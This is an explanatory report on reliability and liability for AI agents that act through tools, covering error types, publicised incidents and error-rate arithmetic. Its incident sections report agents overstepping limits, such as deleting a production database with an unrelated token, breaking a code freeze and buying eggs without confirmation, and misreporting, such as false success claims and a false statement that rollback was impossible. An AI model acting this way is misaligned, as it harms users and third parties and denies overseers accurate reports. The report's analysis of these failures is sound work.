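# Reliability requirements and liability for AI agents that act on external systems

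## What does an AI agent do when it acts on an external system?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call by name, such as a database search or a program that sends email. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives examples ranging from coding assistants and customer service agents to personal assistants with broad control over a user's device.

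Tools connect the model to external systems. An external system is any database, account, service or device outside the model whose state a request can change. When an agent changes one wrongly, somebody may lose data or money. A reliability requirement limits how often such errors may happen, and liability law determines who pays for the loss.

### From a sentence to a changed record

For example, a support worker at an online shop has a customer's file open and types "refund the customer's last order" to an agent. The agent's software sends that sentence to the model along with a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in plain words and a schema, which formally defines the tool's parameters. For a refund, these might be an order number and an amount.

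The model has no direct line to the shop's database. It produces text, and a tool call is text in a fixed format: a structured request, such as "refund order 1182, $40", that software then executes. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, has it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, lists refunds for lost orders among the jobs a tool might do and describes the same back-and-forth. In the shop it goes like this:

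1. The model answers the staff member's sentence with a call to the order-search tool, giving the customer's account number.
2. The software runs the search and sends the result back to the model: the latest order is number 1182, for $40.
3. The model answers with a second call, "refund order 1182, $40".
4. The software checks the call and passes it to the payment company, which starts the refund. The shop's database now lists the order as refunded.
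5. The confirmation goes back to the model, which writes a closing message: the refund is on its way.

The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, because the software keeps running tool calls and returning the results until the model's output contains no more calls. The company that built the agent usually runs these calls with its own code, but Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers.

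A bad call can still fail harmlessly at step 4. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call fit its schema. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the program behind a tool to validate every input and control access. If a call fails validation, the program returns an explanation, such as that the departure date is in the past, and the model can try again with a better value. The test environment in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses a simpler version of this process, in which the agent proposes a call and a fixed program checks that this agent owns the tool and that the parameters are admissible before accessing the database.

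All these checks compare a call with rules that somebody wrote beforehand. They cannot compare it with what the staff member meant.

### How the call can go wrong

The model may pick the wrong tool, such as the shop's tool for issuing store credit instead of its tool for refunding the customer's card. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) sorts these mistakes by how far off the choice is: a plausible tool name that does not exist, a real tool that resembles the right one (a text message in place of an email), or a tool unrelated to the request. An invented name does no damage because the software has nothing to run and returns an error, but a similar tool is more troublesome because the software runs it.

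A model can choose the right tool and still fill in a wrong parameter value. If the schema only requires a number, it will accept a refund of $400 when the right amount is $40. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, call wrong parameter values the most common failure when an agent turns a sound plan into actions. Some of these errors occur because the user left out a value that the tool needs. Models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such failures. That finding comes from a 2024 test called NoisyToolBench, and newer models may well ask more often.

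A wrong target is technically a wrong parameter, and *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) puts a wrong record number in the same category as a wrong date or time. It deserves its own name because the action affects a record that nobody in the conversation is looking at. If the model writes 1128 instead of 1182, the money goes to a different customer, who has little reason to report the error. The request can also be ambiguous, since "last order" might mean the last one placed or the last one delivered. OpenAI advises that, where possible, programmers have code supply an order number the program already has instead of leaving the choice to the model.

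An agent can also make a correct call that nobody authorised. Suppose the staff member only asks whether the order qualifies for a refund, and the agent issues one. For *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) assembled 596 records of agents at work, most of them synthetic, to study mistakes that happen without any attack. In one of their examples, a user asks for a comparison of hotels and the agent books one. They distinguish this from a skipped confirmation, where the user orders a transfer but the agent sends it without confirming the account and the amount. Access controls may catch neither mistake, because the agent's login covers refunds in general, including those that no person has authorised.

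A correct call can also happen twice, because the agent may not know whether the first attempt worked. If the network loses a message and no reply arrives, the software reports a timeout, and the agent cannot tell whether the request never reached the payment company or only the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a split between what the agent sees and what happened on the server. The same split can occur when a new record takes a while to show up in searches, a batch stops halfway, or another program changes the record in the meantime.

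Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, built simulated services to measure how often agents repeat an action after such faults. In the billing service, a second refund of the same charge has no effect, but a second charge takes the customer's money again unless both requests carry the same identifying key. Li proves that checking before retrying does not always prevent this. The first request may have vanished, or it may still be on its way and take effect after a delay δ. Until it takes effect, every check shows no charge in either case. An agent that always finishes the job within a time T when the request has vanished must send a second request by then. If δ is longer than T plus the lag λ before new records become visible, the agent will also send a second request when the first is merely slow, and the customer will pay twice.

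Li's experiment covered 25,930 trials with nine recent models. The strongest models were told to act exactly once. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials where only the reply was lost and an immediate check could reveal what had happened, and in 56% of trials where the first request was still in transit. Li injected these faults deliberately, so the percentages are rates per fault and don't measure how many customers pay twice in ordinary service.

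An agent may also report a success that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 customer service runs from a public benchmark, using models such as GPT-5.2 that newer versions have since replaced. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Of all runs, successful or not, about 6% ended with a false claim.

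A false report hides the earlier mistake from the people who could repair it, although it does not alter the external system. In Li's trials, agents that had duplicated an action reported the job as complete 90% of the time.

### Reads, changes and payments

The same mistake can be harmless or ruin a business, depending on the action. A read, such as looking up an order, leaves the external system unchanged, although a misread order number can lead to a wrong change later. A reversible change is one that staff can undo cheaply, such as a new delivery address entered before the parcel leaves. An irreversible change is one that nobody can undo, or that costs about as much to undo as the loss it causes.

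Payments are a separate class because once money has reached somebody else, getting it back depends on that person, a bank or special rules of law. The shop's refund is a payment, so if the agent sends $400 for a $40 order, the shop has to get $360 back from the customer. Even a prompt repair does not erase the error. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate whether or not the agent later refunds it.

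Tool authors can label their tools along similar lines. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. Any missing label defaults to the worst case. The labels are only hints, and an author can get them wrong or lie. A destructive change is also slightly different from an irreversible one. A tool that sends email could be labeled non-destructive because an email destroys nothing, but the email can't be unsent.

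A tool's label cannot show whether an action can be undone, because that also depends on the system the action affects. Suppose an agent deletes the shop's customer table. If the shop keeps a recent copy somewhere the agent's login cannot reach, staff can restore the table and lose only the changes made since that copy. If there is no copy, or the copy is in the same storage and the command wipes both, the records are lost for good. The agent cannot tell from the text of the call which of these situations it is in.

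A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund.

### Who controls what

Several companies and people stand behind one refund. The table follows IMDA's working list of actors, with the shop as the example.

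| Party | In the shop example | Controls | Has little say over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The company that trains the model | Training, safety tests, stated limits on use | How businesses use the model and what users type |
| Application provider | The company that builds the support agent on the model | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How the shop relies on the agent, and the quality of the shop's data |
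| Tool provider | The payment company that offers the refund function | The tool's code, access controls, limits on the rate of calls | When an agent calls the tool, and why |
| Deployer | The shop | The agent's tasks, its permissions to read, write or delete, human oversight | Design flaws in the product, outages in other companies' tools |
| User | The staff member | The wording of the request, approvals, supervision while the agent works | Design flaws, outages |
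| Third party | A stranger whose card the agent charges by mistake | Almost nothing | All of the above |

Sources use different names for these roles. IMDA calls the application provider the "system provider". Shavit and colleagues use "system deployer" for the company that builds and runs the product, whereas the deployer in the table is the organisation that puts the agent into use. "Developers", in the plural, means the model developer and the application provider together. One company can hold several roles. For example, a shop that builds its own agent is both application provider and deployer.

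Along this chain, the parties with more control over the model know less about where it is used. The shop knows its refund rules but cannot retrain the model, and the model developer, who can change how the model behaves, knows little about the shop. Shavit and colleagues use the plane ticket example to show how this lets each party blame the others. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

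### Four legal ideas

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. The parties can use it to decide in advance who bears which losses, and a supplier with enough bargaining power can use it to disclaim liability for most of them. A contract ordinarily binds and protects only the people who made it, a rule called privity, so the stranger whose card was wrongly charged cannot enforce a promise that the application provider made to the shop.

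Negligence is liability for loss caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty sets, and so caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A negligence claim does not require a contract, so it is the natural claim for a third party.

Strict liability does not require proof of fault, but the claimant must still connect the harm to the defendant and, under product liability law, show that the product was defective. Legislators and courts have mostly limited it to defective products and unusually dangerous activities. The lawyers in IMDA's working group disagreed over whether it should also apply to agents.

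Many of the mistakes an agent can make through a tool call cause pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury or from damage to the claimant's property. An example is the money a shop loses when an agent issues a mistaken refund. Many common law courts allow negligence claims for such loss only in limited circumstances.

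## What damage have agents' errors done so far?

Most of the agent errors reported in the news have been deletions of data. In the best documented case, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 PocketOS had an agent at work in its staging environment, a copy of the software where programmers try out changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder posted on X the next day. The task was routine and did not call for deleting anything. According to Crane, it went wrong like this:

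1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login did not fit the system it was meant for.
2. It looked for another credential and found an API token in an unrelated file. An API token works like a password for software. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. With the token, the agent sent Railway one request to delete a storage volume, which is roughly a virtual disk.
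4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, which customers depend on, and the backups, and both were deleted in nine seconds.

Crane did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. He writes that every Railway token carries full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagrees in Railway's statement on the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to the whole account.

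The missing confirmation was a known gap. Railway waited 48 hours before wiping a volume that a customer deleted in its dashboard, but applied no delay to requests sent by software. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer writing as antjanlaban reported on Railway's support forum that they had used the same request on the wrong one of two volumes and lost their production data (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this may well have been a human error. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the delay to requests from software after the PocketOS case.

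The agent also had written instructions. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted its rules and listed the ways it had broken them. This "confession" got most of the headlines, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The rule it quoted is more informative. It forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway is not a git command, so read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion. Crane's main complaint still applies, though. He says an instruction to a model is only advice, and he wants the systems that receive the calls to enforce the rules.

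At first the loss looked permanent. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people turned up to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

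PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab, who writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up any. (This account seems inconsistent with what Railway's employee had told antjanlaban.) Crane confirmed the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes him and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as agreeing that the repair took about 30 minutes once the two were in touch. By then, most of the outage had passed without anyone at PocketOS knowing that the deletion could be reversed.

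PocketOS and the rental businesses had a weekend of emergency work and disrupted trade. The rental businesses were third parties, since they had bought PocketOS's software but had no agreement about the agent. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation, though Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says that Railway appeared to admit some fault and that Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement about their part.

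Several accounts misidentified the companies involved, which matters when the question is who should pay. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operated Cursor, which was the product of a separate company, Anysphere. Leib calls Cursor Railway's product. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used a key to Amazon's cloud service, but Railway confirmed in its statement that it hosted the database and that the agent used a Railway token.

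### Two cases from 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes the code and works with the app's database. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent on a front end for a collection of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. When he came back, the live database was gone. Tom's Hardware puts the loss at the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, a count taken from the agent's reply to Lemkin.

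The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed this and called the deletion "unacceptable". The company then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change live code.

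The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and in a post that LatestLY reproduces he wrote that "the rollback did work". The agent's false statement hid a way to repair the damage, unlike the false claims of success that Advani counted, which hid errors. A more trusting user might have given up on the data. The incident took up Lemkin's time and worried him. NDTV reports that Masad promised to refund him for the trouble and to investigate what had gone wrong.

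The other case from 2025 involved a much smaller sum. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address. To let it search, he logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking of the credit cards he had saved there.

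Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. He later learned from an alert on his phone that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. With the tip, delivery and other fees, the bill came to $31.43, though Operator reported a total of $19.68.

Operator bought the eggs without anyone's authorisation, using access that Fowler had granted for a search. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it skipped that step. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that OpenAI had seen this before. Fowler received the eggs and mentions no refund, so he seems to have paid for them himself.

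### Deletions later in 2026

At the end of July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), presents the incident as a lesson in how unrestricted rights can harm a developer. The agent was carrying out a migration, a change to how or where a database stores its data. The setup had no barrier between the test system and the live one. Unlike PocketOS, the developer could restore only part of the data from backups.

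Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argued on the same day that such wipes are failures of tools, not of agents. Madden was writing on the blog of Prisma, which has database tools to sell and perhaps a reputation to protect, as Antipov lists its name among the tags for the July case. The argument still has some merit, because a delay on Railway's side would have made the agent's request at PocketOS harmless. But it doesn't explain why the agent sent the request, and after a company fixes one tool, its agent can still misuse others.

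In September a developer reportedly lost 48,000 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands directly on a user's computer. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds, or about 466 files a second. At that rate, a person who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files. The second TechRadar headline includes the word "allegedly", and the story seems to rest on the developer's account alone.

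The television case of October 2026 calls for similar caution. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an unsupervised agent with access to the production server wiped a show's finished season weeks before its release. The deletion erased months of editing and left the show unable to air. If the report is right, no software company can restore the lost work unless an intact copy turns up.

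In two similar reported cases, the person who gave an agent a task lost files because of its error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent making a routine backup mistook a developer's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, for a temporary copy and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that another agent, which was supposed to renumber pages, instead deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

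IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* (2026) describes a personal assistant that exploited a flaw in an Australian gym's booking system and deleted a stranger's reservation to help its owner. The harm was slight, but it fell on an outsider who had never agreed to the assistant's use.

### What a collection of incidents can show

A single case proves that a failure is possible, and a handful can reveal causes that recur across products. In these cases, the agent usually had far more access than its task needed. At PocketOS, at Replit and in the July migration, the separation between the test and live systems was too weak to stop a mistaken command. The rules that should have protected Crane and Lemkin were written instructions that the model could fail to follow. Operator's confirmation step also failed, although OpenAI had built it into the product. Whether a deletion caused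 permanent loss depended on whether there were copies that the agent could not reach.

We can't tell from these stories how much each cause raises the risk, because nobody writes about the companies, presumably many, that give agents broad credentials and have never lost a file.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from public cases alone, either. Suppose that agents carry out *N* actions, that a share *p* of them go wrong, and that a share *r* of the errors become public. The number of public cases is then *N* × *p* × *r*. Ten public cases could come from a million actions with an error rate of one in 1,000, if 1% of the errors become public. They could also come from 100 million actions with an error rate of one in a million, a thousand times lower, if 10% of the errors become public.

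For the same reason, the stories are a poor guide to which products are safest. Claude models appear in most of the 2026 cases, which might mean that they make more of these errors or that more programmers trust them with this work.

Even the number of known cases is uncertain. The *Cursor* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists only the PocketOS deletion by the company's coding agent. Crane's post alone mentions several other cases, including a user who lost a dissertation and another whose agent ran more commands after being told to run nothing. Crane was angry with Cursor when he compiled these examples, so they need checking before they are counted.

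Collections can also overstate severity, because they tend to keep the first and worst version of a story. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", and OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss", but both customers got their data back.

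The bias towards dramatic cases probably distorts the picture most. People notice a wiped database within minutes, and an apology from the agent makes a good headline. A refund of $400 instead of $40, or one sent to the wrong customer, may go unnoticed for months and then be mistaken for a clerical error. Almost none of the known cases involve such errors, even though customer service agents routinely issue refunds and change records.

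## Why is an error rate that suits an assistant too high for an agent that acts?

An assistant that only answers questions can be wrong quite often and still be worth using. Designers have good reasons to accept that error rate, but those reasons depend on what happens after a mistake, which changes when the software can issue refunds or delete files.

### How designers judge an assistant's errors

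User-experience researchers typically measure whether people complete their tasks with a product and how satisfied they are afterwards. They also look at how easily people notice and correct a mistake. If a music service suggests a dull song, the listener skips it in a second and hardly thinks less of the service.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 popular products. The paper notes that errors are common in AI products, which makes it hard to follow the older design principle of preventing errors. Several guidelines therefore advise designers to tell users how often the system may be wrong, make bad suggestions easy to dismiss, and make partly correct ones easy to fix. Microsoft's page on making such fixes easy, *Guideline 9*, gives the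 example of a navigation app that lets drivers change part of a suggested route if they know of construction there.

Amershi and colleagues describe earlier work by Eric Horvitz on when software should act on an uncertain guess and when it should wait for the user, given the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. For most assistants, though, a wrong guess does so little harm that the choice hardly matters.

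### Four assumptions that fail

Tolerating an assistant's error rate makes sense if the user sees a mistake before it takes effect and can correct it easily, the person who accepts the risk bears the loss, and mistakes are similar in size. An agent can violate all four conditions in a single task.

A shop worker who asks an assistant to draft an email reads it before the customer does. If an agent sends the email, the worker may see only the agent's closing message. Fowler learned from a phone alert that Operator had already paid $31 for his eggs.

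Correction also becomes expensive, and sometimes impossible. Even at PocketOS, which got its data back, the rental businesses lost most of a weekend.

Those businesses had not chosen to use the agent, whereas a driver who follows a bad route wastes their own time and can stop using the app. When someone else bears the loss, the usual measures can count a harmful action as a success. The assistant that deleted a stranger's gym reservation was helping its owner, who might have rated it highly for completing the task.

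The last assumption fails because a few of an agent's steps carry most of the risk. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied runs from τ-bench, a simulated customer service test with airline and retail tasks. Only 14–18% of the steps changed anything, for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. The researchers compared each run with a correct solution and counted the extra or missing steps. Each extra or missing step of the kind that changed something cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task. Lookups and other steps that changed nothing cut the odds by only 1% to 19% when extra or missing, and in three of the six comparisons the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

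This contrast is partly due to the scoring, since τ-bench checks the final state of the database, which a lookup cannot change. But a shop owner would probably judge the agent in much the same way.

### How errors add up over a long task

Accuracy of 99% looks very good for an assistant's answers but worse for an agent's tool calls, because one task may need many calls. If each call is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a task of *N* calls contains no wrong call is *p*^*N*.

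| Correct calls | Tasks of 1 call with no error | Tasks of 20 calls with no error | Tasks of 100 calls with no error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of its calls right will make an error in nearly one in five 20-call tasks and in just over half of 69-call tasks. To complete 99% of 20-call tasks without an error, it can get only about one call in 2,000 wrong.

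In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with a success rate of *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Raising *p* by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, increases the length at which half of all tasks succeed from 69 steps to 693. They present this as an illustration because it assumes a constant error rate per step and an agent that never corrects itself.

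### Why the steps are not independent

One mistake can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of repeated agent runs, controlled for model and task, in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual path if the previous call had strayed.

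Dependence between failures can also make long tasks succeed more often than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated web services, first on single subtasks and then on chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%.

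Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster in a few chains. Grading is also more lenient for chains, because it checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls, which suggests that agents skipped a good deal of unchecked work. I would therefore not attribute the whole gap to competence.

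Other data fit the simple formula better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how well several curves fit 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve like *p*^*N*, where the success rate falls by the same proportion with each added step. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a fixed risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. By 2026 he had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk changes within a task, even if a constant-risk model fits them well, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure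 per step and the other half 10%. The average risk among runs still going starts at 5.5% and falls towards 1% as runs of the riskier tasks fail, even though the risk per step in each task stays the same.

Clustering changes how many tasks contain an error, but not the total number of errors. With an average error rate of 1% per call, 1,000 tasks of 20 calls contain about 200 wrong calls. If the errors are independent, they affect about 182 tasks. If they come in groups of ten, each within a single task, they affect only 20 tasks, and 98% of tasks have no errors. A shop that loses the same amount of money on each wrong call loses as much in either case.

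### What repair can and cannot do

An agent that notices and repairs its errors can succeed much more often than *p*^*N*. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond recovery. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that the ability to repair errors can matter as much as the ability to avoid them.

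*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors didn't help, as agents finished 18.0% of those runs. Errors may be easier to recover from in easier tasks, which agents are also more likely to finish, so recovery may not account for the whole difference.

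An agent that can do a task may still fail to recover when something goes wrong. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with the confirmation of a completed action lost on the way back. The agents, built on two small open-weight models, finished 84% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they handled the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Simply trying again caused a harmful error of its own in 53% of trials, by duplicating the completed action.

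An agent also has to correct an error before it causes irreversible damage. If it misreads an order number during a lookup, it can look again. If it has already deleted the only copy of a file, noticing the mistake won't restore the file, and the pessimistic assumption behind *p*^*N* is correct. Suppose three of the 20 calls in a task are irreversible and the agent catches every other error in time. At 99% accuracy per call, 97% of tasks then end without irreversible damage, which is much better than 82% but still means damage in about 30 of every 1,000 tasks.

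### Two agents with the same success rate

Two agents with the same success rate can cause very different losses. If each completes 98% of 10,000 tasks, each fails 200 times. The first agent's failures might all be badly worded emails that each take $5 of somebody's time to correct, for a total of $1,000. The second might send 195 such emails and delete five customer databases at a cost of $20,000 each, for a total of $100,975.

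In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University make the same objection to average success rates. They borrow a formula from safety engineering that defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and disastrously in the other 1%.

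Severity scores need a wide enough scale, though. Their scale gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. If a badly worded email counts as low and a deletion as high, the first agent scores 0.9950 for safety and the second 0.9946. The deletion gets four times the weight of the email, but in this example it costs 4,000 times as much.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues note that one agent may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, while another with equal accuracy fails on different tasks each time. A shop could send the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it couldn't do this with the second agent's because it wouldn't know in advance which they were.

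### Reviewed work and final output

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect (as with coding assistants and search tools), from automation, where the output is the final action (as with customer service chatbots and unattended workflows). They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call the lower requirement for reviewed tools a reliability "discount".

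The distinction applies better to individual actions than to whole products. Cursor is a coding assistant, and a programmer may well review the code it writes, but nobody at PocketOS reviewed its request to delete the storage volume. A deployer who classed the whole product as augmentation would have accepted an assistant's error rate for an action that nobody checked.

One reply is that reviewers miss errors, so reviewed and final output differ less than they seem to. The size of the discount does depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, each wrong refund loses the shop $360, and a worker checks every refund before it goes out. (This leaves out the cost of the worker's time.)

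- If the worker catches 90% of the errors, two of the 20 errors in every 1,000 refunds get through, and the shop loses $720. An agent without review would need an error rate of 0.2% per refund to do as well.
- If the worker catches only half, ten errors get through and the shop loses $3,600. An agent without review would match that with an error rate of 1%.

If a reviewer catches a share *d* of errors, an unreviewed agent must have an error rate 1 − *d* times that of a reviewed one to cause the same loss. As *d* approaches zero, the two error rates become equal.

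The reply seems right to me, but it's a reason to require more reliability from reviewed agents, not to accept less from unreviewed ones. A careless reviewer makes a reviewed agent more dangerous without making an unreviewed one any safer. Wang and colleagues note that what a reviewer can do depends on workload and the available evidence. A worker approving hundreds of refunds a day might well notice one for $40,000, but an order number with two digits swapped looks as plausible as the right one.

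## How low should the error rate be for each kind of action?

Whether an agent should act without a check for errors depends on how often it errs, how much harm an error would do, and how much time and money the check would take.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent gets an action wrong with probability *p*, each error costs *L*, and a check costing *c* catches a share *d* of the errors. Without the check, the average loss per action is *pL*. With it, the shop pays *c* every time and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors that slip past. Acting unchecked is cheaper when

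*pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

which simplifies to *p* × *L* × *d* < *c*. The highest error rate at which the agent should act unchecked is therefore *c*/(*L* × *d*).

These examples assume that the check catches every error (*d* = 1). If a wrong refund costs $200 and a worker's check costs $2, the limit is an error rate of 1%. If a wrong deletion costs $500,000 and an engineer's check costs $5, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

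A poor check raises the limit. If the worker catches only half of the wrong refunds, the limit becomes 2%, at which point the shop loses $4 per refund. That is a bad result, and the higher limit means only that this check isn't worth $2. The shop may do better with another check or with no agent at all.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the rule to errors that spread. If errors stay separate, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action, *h*, exceeds the cost of a review, *c*, and nothing otherwise. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, the harm per action is multiplied by 1 + β*a*, where *a* is the share of actions left unreviewed. The best value of *a* is then (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), if that lies between 0 and 1. In one example, *h* is a third of *c*, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, whereas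 the simpler rule is to review none. The formula treats all actions alike, so it doesn't show which actions to review.

### Where averages mislead

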